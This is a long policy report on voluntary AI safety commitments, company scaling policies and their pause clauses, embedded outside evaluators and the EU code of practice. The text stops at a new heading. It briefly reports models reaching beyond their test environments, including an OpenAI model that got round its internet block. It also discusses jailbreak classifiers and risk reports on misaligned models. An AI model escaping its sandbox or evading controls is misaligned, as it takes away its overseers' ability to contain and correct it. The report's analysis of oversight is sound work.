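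| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking audio and images | 4 | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they made no audio or image models |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also good advertising |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | Few companies showed that their safety teams had real authority |
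| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens to understand AI |

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The 17% for protecting weights comes from the paper's abstract, but the main text gives 22.9%. The difference is due to Palantir, which the paper lists among the companies that scored zero but gives full marks in the results table. The overall average rounds to 53% either way. The points for marking audio and images affect the average more. Eight companies got all four of these points automatically, and the average falls to 50% if those four indicators aren't counted for them.

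Two of the researchers scored every case separately before comparing answers, and they agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%. That is only moderate agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree on about half, though the researchers call it substantial. They blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. If two people with the same scoring guide disagree on about a quarter of the cases, a company can nearly always find a reading under which it has met its commitments.

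The scores measure only what the companies disclosed. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept quiet about excellent security would get the same score as one with no security. Only the sixth commitment required the companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to reveal how they protect their model weights, since thieves could use the information. A company could also earn a point by describing a programme that worked badly.

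We also can't tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the promises. OpenAI had already hired more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, so its good score for red-teaming partly reflects a practice that predates the promises. King and Lenox could use an emissions register to compare members of Responsible Care with other firms, but nobody has similar data on AI developers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's business.

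A year after the first seven companies made their promises, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked them what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, marking AI-generated content and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting. Her findings broadly agree with the later scores, though both rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

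Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what each company must achieve and what evidence would be enough to show it. They would also tailor the commitments to each company, since it makes little sense to ask a company that trains hardly any models to guard model weights. Finally, they would have each company report publicly on its progress, perhaps six months after signing, and state what it had changed because of the commitment. These reports would give outsiders something to check, though companies would be tempted to claim credit for changes they had already planned.

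### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The group was more international than the one at the White House. It included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The American start-up Magic, Nvidia, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

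Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul text had a deadline. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep the risk below them, and describe what the company would do if it could not. As a last resort, the company was not to develop or deploy the model at all. This commitment to pause was strong on paper, but each company chose its own thresholds and could withhold commercially sensitive details.

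Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they already had most of what was due. Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025. xAI had only a draft ready in time for the Paris summit that month. It promised a revised version within three months but published it after six.

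In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies, including Nvidia and xAI, whose policy was a draft. The list omitted IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, all of which had signed in Seoul, as well as 01.AI and MiniMax. The late companies faced no penalty. Inflection had a fair excuse, since Microsoft had hired most of its staff before the summit and it no longer competed at the frontier, but Mistral and Zhipu were still releasing large models.

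Five large organisations published the same kind of document within ten days in February, which is fairly good evidence that the promise changed what companies did. It helped that the task was specific and that anyone could see who had not finished it. But writing a policy is much easier for a company than delaying a model, and the frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul vary widely in what they require.

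### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

The document, one page of text and one of signatures, has two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* both call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is most likely the title of the signed document. Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. "Super intelligence" is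 his preferred term for AI, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it.

The text describes four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and they are supposed to keep models from hacking into other systems.
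2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The arrangement resembles how banks supervise their own risk-taking. The part about hacking responded to recent incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments.

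*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies "should" establish the four layers. "Should" is weaker than "will", because a company that ignores a recommendation has not clearly broken its word. Free Press Journal's article uses "must" and "mandates", but those are the reporter's words and do not appear in the passages it quotes. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the document also says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

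Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements and carried no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad uses of AI, but left out the Federal Trade Commission. Marchant expected that agency to act against companies that break their public promises.

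The third layer is the most valuable addition, since the 2023 commitments asked for outside red-teamers but no outside auditor. However, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a company with lax controls that worked as designed could pass. The auditor reports to the company's board and has no duty to publish anything. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can remove the directors who oversee its safety work.

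Secret audits also do little about the race between companies, because they don't help a developer find out quickly that a rival has stopped being careful. An auditor who reports only to Anthropic's board, for example, does not reassure OpenAI. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The meetings might help them learn more about each other, but they could also use them to agree on standards they all find comfortable.

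Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have had a large part in writing the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said he began thinking about it at a White House state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes reports that he then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, though both had signed earlier pledges in 2023 and at Seoul.

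Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, writes that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's measures, including internal controls, and that such controls do not always stop a model from misbehaving. For example, an OpenAI model had recently got around a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet. The accord mostly adds checks on controls the companies already have, which could still be useful if the checks reveal which controls fail.

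### Supporters, critics and the first deadlines

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasts Sacks's satisfaction with the caution of Amodei, who signed the accord but called it only "a start". Amodei also told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

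Zuckerberg likewise described it as a start, and Huang said that safety and innovation did not conflict. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

The supporters' best argument is that six rivals agreed on a common structure in about a week, while Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the House AI task force's proposals obsolete, and opponents blocked an AI bill in the Senate on the day the accord was signed. If the choice was between this accord and nothing, the accord was better. However, Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, so he was partly responsible for there being so few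 alternatives.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" could reduce the harm. He pointed out that the developers make the unsafe decisions while the American public suffers the consequences. This is a sound objection to treating the accord as a complete policy, because none of the four layers makes releasing a dangerous model more expensive. It is a less persuasive argument against having auditors at all, since a regulator or a court would also need evidence of what happened inside the company.

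The accord at first set no deadlines. In December 2026 the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, the government's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting.

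LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. "Voluntary" is the better description, but the dates are still a real improvement because journalists can ask each company to name its auditor after 31 December. They will find it much harder to learn whether the minimum standards are any good, since each company writes its own.

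### The Dumfries House Principles

In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles in Britain. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The king spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement" during the process.

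In ten principles, the companies promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", keep humans in control of them, protect the environment, and respect fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. They resemble the lists of the late 2010s more than the Seoul commitments. Almost any developer would say that its models are honest by design, and the word "honest" is too vague on its own for a critic to prove otherwise.

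Of the four texts, only the Dumfries House Principles give the environment a central place. Microsoft signed them, though it had stayed out of the September accord. A company gives up very little by signing a statement this general, which probably makes signatures easier to collect.

| Text | Precision | Verification | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Eight subjects, mostly without measures or dates | Companies describe their own conduct, and outsiders can score what they publish | Bad publicity |
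| Seoul commitments, 2024 | One document with required contents and a deadline, but thresholds that each company sets | Anyone can see whether the document exists, but not whether the company follows it | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, 2026 | Four layers of oversight, with dates added later and no minimum level of safety | An external auditor reports to the company's board | A "moral" obligation |
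| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Ten general aims | No checks announced | Unclear |

The Seoul commitments are the most precise of the four, and the September accord has the best provision for checking what happens inside a company. Governments could have combined the two by asking each company to publish its auditor's findings on a fixed date, with security details removed. Any refusal would have been public, but the arrangement would still have relied on embarrassment, which did not persuade Mistral or Zhipu to meet the Seoul deadline and weighs little against the revenue from a new frontier model.

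## Company safety frameworks and the loss of the pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

The Seoul commitments left each company to write its own safety framework. Anthropic had published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to publish one.

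### From a threshold to a decision

To set a capability threshold, a company starts from a disaster it wants to prevent, such as an amateur releasing a deadly virus, and works out which model capabilities would make it much more likely. Staff then test how close new models are to the threshold. For some dangers, the company is supposed to have the stronger safeguards ready before training the model further, not just before releasing it. Some safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help, and others stop thieves from copying the model's weights.

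Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because in 2023 it could not say what models several generations away would need.

The tests are the weakest part of these frameworks. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may be unable to do it, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to get it to succeed. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. The company judged that none of these lapses had made its models much riskier, and it extended the interval between full rounds from three months to six. It reasonably argued that rushing makes tests worse, but it also decided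 for itself how serious the missed deadline was and what the new one should be.

Under the current policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and collect comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the company goes ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the directors. The board and the trust must both approve going ahead if the case for it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

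The same two officials also propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. No outsider can block a change. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share-sale filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Biological weapons and the safeguards of May 2025

A model reaches Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use them. Because nobody can test this directly, Anthropic used quizzes on laboratory methods, interviews with specialists and trials in which volunteers planned how they would obtain a weapon.

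In one trial described in Claude Opus 4's system card, volunteers with only the internet scored an average of 25% on their plans, while those who also had the model scored 63%. That is about two and a half times as high, but the groups were small, and a written plan is much easier to produce than a working weapon. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models had passed the threshold, but it could not say whether Opus 4 had, so it released the model on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on.

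The main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. In Anthropic's published tests of a prototype, they cut the success rate of attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computing power needed to run the model by almost 24%, which Anthropic then worked to reduce. Vetted researchers who need to discuss dangerous biology can get exemptions, and the company pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold them. The weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives the security team more time to notice a theft.

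Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers and describes the overall burden as reasonable. The best evidence that a company's own framework can constrain it is that Anthropic spent money and research time, and accepted that its product would sometimes refuse harmless questions, before it had proof that the model was dangerous. OpenAI took similar precautions for its ChatGPT agent two months later. The frameworks may have spread good practice, or both companies may have done much the same without them, since neither wanted its product linked to an epidemic.

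Anthropic also narrowed its security standard shortly before having to meet it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. The previous version had not required ASL-3 security to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from stealing the model's weights. The new one extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone whom a state had recruited or coerced. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users getting past the classifiers, not from a few employees who might steal the weights. That is plausible, but an outside regulator would probably have questioned the timing of the change.

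Testing has become harder since then. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't use them to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. More powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. This is the pacing problem within a single company, and more freedom to amend the policy does little to solve it.

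### How the exceptions grew

Anthropic could afford the safeguards against biological weapons, so it never had to choose between adopting them and pausing. Until February 2026, it described its whole safety policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate protections were in place.

The pause commitment had an exception from the start. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. Almost no ordinary rivalry would have met that standard.

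The second version, from October 2024, contained a much broader competitor clause. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures, even if the rival was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. Anthropic said it would then also press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that this clause made all the company's commitments conditional in principle, though many readers took the pause commitment to be binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

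| Version | Promise to pause | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Yes, for training and release | Anthropic may loosen its rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Yes, for training and release | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise | Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead, or to match rivals that all have strong safety measures |
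| 3.4, July 2026 | No general promise, but Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases | Same as in version 3.0 |

Version 3.0 reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic previously needed evidence that a rival was careless before it could lower its safeguards from a strong default. The default is now weaker, and Anthropic must strengthen it only if it has evidence about its rivals.

The duty to delay applies only to models that pass the policy's highest threshold, for automated research, and only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the danger. The duty therefore doesn't cover a close race in which at least one developer is careless. In the race model, danger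 is greatest in that situation, and a promise to be careful would matter most there. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either condition is met.

In April 2026, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. It had always had that freedom, as every company does. Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, when version 3.4 was still current.

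### What replaced the promise

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For biological weapons, the company still commits to protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At higher thresholds, its own plans differ more from its recommendations. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models could greatly speed up AI research have security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, enough to resist theft by most states. It used to require about the same level of itself, but now promises ambitious security research instead.

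Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals with target dates. The company doesn't treat them as hard commitments, but it will report whether it meets them and tries not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one goal on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal method of finding ways past its biological-weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic compared an automated system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. The work was useful and checkable, but it was also research the company wanted to do, and nobody else graded the result.

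Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the company's released models and some that only employees use, and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining danger. GovAI's researchers knew of no other frontier company that did this in a structured way. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also contains Claude's review of the assessment of Anthropic's models. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the report is about whether models like it can be trusted, though it may well find errors in the argument.

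Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if a model has passed the automated-research threshold and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. Since April, the trust has also been able to request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their own findings. A separate outside check, about once a year, covers only whether the company followed its procedures.

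Later versions have both tightened and loosened these rules. Anthropic had promised to show fully unredacted reports to all staff with normal clearance, but in July it changed this to at least 200 employees. The company had grown, and leaks were a real concern. But employees who know what the public version leaves out are among the few people who could object if it is misleading, so reducing their number makes such objections less likely.

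### Whether the reasons hold up

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while its rivals continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious, but the company conceded in the same text that the situation had "not yet arisen", and its old competitor clause would already have let it avoid pausing if it did.

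Williams and Freund think such a clause is worse than it looks, because a company that wants to use it has a reason to argue that its model adds little danger, even when it adds a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They conclude that openly dropping the promise was better than leaving it in place when the company was unlikely to honour it. Their first reaction had been rather negative, and they still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks.

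Anthropic's second reason was that the thresholds were ambiguous. The biological tests support this, and so does its experience with automated research. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. That was the threshold at which Anthropic would have had to show how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. But an unclear result doesn't require a weaker rule. Anthropic had responded to doubt about Opus 4 by adding the safeguards.

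It also complained that governments had acted slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, which was largely true of the American federal government. GovAI's researchers replied that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development.

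Finally, Anthropic argued that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's judgment that the highest level of security, which would protect against the most capable states' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is probably correct, but the pause commitment existed for this case. If a model needs protection that nobody can provide, a company that promised to wait must wait. Keeping the promise could therefore have required a large sacrifice, but that isn't evidence that it was badly designed.

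Critics say that Anthropic broke its word by dropping the pause commitment. Strictly, the company withdrew the commitment before having to act on it, but the complaint is still reasonable because other people had relied on the commitment. Amodei writes that many employees joined because of a responsible practice Anthropic was known for, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He calls this a race to the top, which depends on recruits believing that the practice will last.

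Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports.

### Competitor clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic's rivals had written exceptions into their own frameworks well before February 2026. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI may lower these requirements if it confirms that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

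In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented some measures as recommendations to the industry, a year before Anthropic did the same. Google reasoned that these measures do little good unless everyone takes them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Meta's framework of February 2025 has no separate clause about rivals because its threshold already takes their models into account. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes the framework lists, if Meta could not reduce the risk. A model would not meet that threshold if a rival's model already gave the same help.

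| Company and version | Who makes the final decision | What a careless rival changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board and trust in some cases | Removes the duty to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal safety group, though the board can reverse the decision | Allows lower safeguards, with a public announcement |
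| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Internal councils | May affect whether Google adopts some measures |
| Meta, February 2025 | Senior managers | Can keep a model below the highest threshold |

OpenAI's clause is the best of these because outsiders would learn that the company had used it. But the clauses can trigger one another. Suppose a developer with no framework releases a model that helps people make a weapon. Meta's next model no longer adds anything unique, so Meta may continue. OpenAI may then lower its safeguards to just above that developer's level. Each company could follow its own text while protection across the industry fell towards the level of the least careful developer.

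None of the four gives an outsider the power to stop a release. OpenAI's safety group and Anthropic's reviewers can object, but the people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue. A board can overrule those decision-makers, but its directors also have to consider revenue.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, regularly asks independent experts to grade developers on safety. For the July 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. The best grade was C+, the same as a year earlier. The index also found that companies had weakened their pledges to pause.

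The institute is not a neutral publisher, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models and still campaigns on the risks of AI. It also chooses the indicators and the reviewers, and reviewers who think no current safeguards are adequate will give low marks. A C+ is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a company is. The finding about pause pledges deserves more confidence because anyone can compare the old and new texts, and Anthropic's changelog supports it in the best-known case.

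Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments using yes-or-no questions that another researcher could repeat. The reviewers for the index give letter grades instead, which lets them consider quality, such as whether a published test is any good, but makes it harder to explain exactly why a company got a C+ and not a B.

### A threshold reached and a delay without a rule

In November 2026 Anthropic reached the highest threshold in its policy, the one for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November in which the company "made a determination that we have met this threshold". The company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

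A company can meet the threshold in either of two ways. The first is if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to doing. The second is if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with AI's contribution to the research a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

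This threshold has been difficult to define, and Anthropic rewrote it in April and again in July. Under the July version, a company did not cross the threshold if progress stayed constant only because AI made up for a slowdown elsewhere. A company could therefore depend on AI for much of its research without crossing it. Anthropic's reason, that the threshold should detect self-reinforcing progress, is defensible, but the change raised the threshold a few months before Anthropic reached it.

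METR, the nonprofit evaluator that counted the frameworks after Seoul, read the unredacted section on automated research in the August Risk Report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. From Anthropic's private figures, it calculated a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. The public could not have found the difference between the two versions, which is a good argument for outside review.

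Under version 2.2, a dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required at least security against theft by states, and a pause if Anthropic could not provide it. Under version 3.4, the same acceleration triggers the company's own plans, such as keeping records of all critical development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. The announcement gives some support to GovAI's point about incentives, since the company admitted passing a threshold once the admission required little of it. It also shows what the public lost, because such a warning now has far fewer consequences.

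Twenty days later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve security and alignment, and promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

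*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Both accounts can be true, but only a delay in pretraining limits what curious researchers can explore as well as what the company can sell.

The delay partly contradicts Mowshowitz's conclusion in October that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It also hurt the company less than its argument about rivals might suggest, at least on the first day, when its shares rose 15.9%. A one-day rise can have many causes, and the price would probably react differently if a competitor took Anthropic's customers in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally.

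No commitment required the delay, so it is evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted, not that the policy could constrain them. They can end it in January without changing the policy. OpenAI also paused training for a time in 2026, so voluntary pauses are possible in this industry, but the public can't know in advance when a company will choose one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access like that of employees. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had such access and compared them to the bank examiners who work inside the institutions they supervise. Anthropic can't veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

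The first results show the arrangement's value and limits. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. However, the redactions covered forecasts for future models. Zinner observes that Anthropic based its decision about the threshold on such expectations, so readers can't check much of the evidence for it.

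Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The race model partly supports this reasoning, since rivals that learn how capable the leader is may take more risks to catch up. A sensible compromise would be to have an evaluator check the company's safeguards in full and keep its technical secrets confidential. This works less well when the confidential information is also the evidence of danger, as it was with the forecasts.

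In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Four organisations with different methods are more likely to notice a problem than one. But the agreed scope may exclude the area where the problem is, and even a few weeks' delay can mean the warning comes after the model's release.

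Bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can fine or restrict the bank. METR can publish its concerns or leave, but leaving would end the access that makes its opinion valuable. The evaluators should still make it harder for a company to misrepresent its conduct, which would be an improvement on letting companies judge their own compliance with the frameworks they wrote.

They also depend on employees willing to speak to them. On 9 October, six days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

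The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. OpenAI may have had a legitimate rule about confidential information and good evidence that the three broke it. Even so, colleagues who don't know exactly where the three went wrong may decide to tell evaluators as little as possible. Anthropic's policy is meant to reduce this fear through anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a ban on contracts that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's agreement with METR, about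 a month after the dismissals, could also help if it makes clear what employees may share.

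## The European code of practice for general-purpose models, 2024 to 2026

Nearly all the companies with safety frameworks sell their models in Europe, where the AI Act has required them to assess and reduce certain dangers since 2 August 2025. The Act states these duties in a few sentences. The voluntary code of practice gives specific steps for meeting them, many of which the companies had already promised in their own frameworks.

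### Why the EU chose a code

Article 53 of the Act requires almost every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, and have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 also requires providers of models that pose a systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

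Laws of this type normally leave such details to harmonised standards, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Standards would have come too late for duties that began a year after the Act entered into force, so lawmakers provided for a code that experts could write in months, due by 2 May 2025. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) describes the code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard. Nobody had requested such a standard by October 2026, so the code will probably have to serve in its place for years.

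Providers that sign the code can use it to prove compliance with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. The Commission accepts in its *General FAQ* that signatories may need some time to carry out all the measures, such as those on cybersecurity.

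Following the code gives weaker protection than following a harmonised standard. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

A provider that doesn't sign the code has the same duties and must show by other means that it meets them. Nemitz and Oueslati, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), expect such a provider to need comparable methods of its own and evidence that they work equally well. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that the AI Office may also examine the provider more closely. In practice, the code is likely to become the standard for judging even companies that reject it.

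### Nine months of drafting

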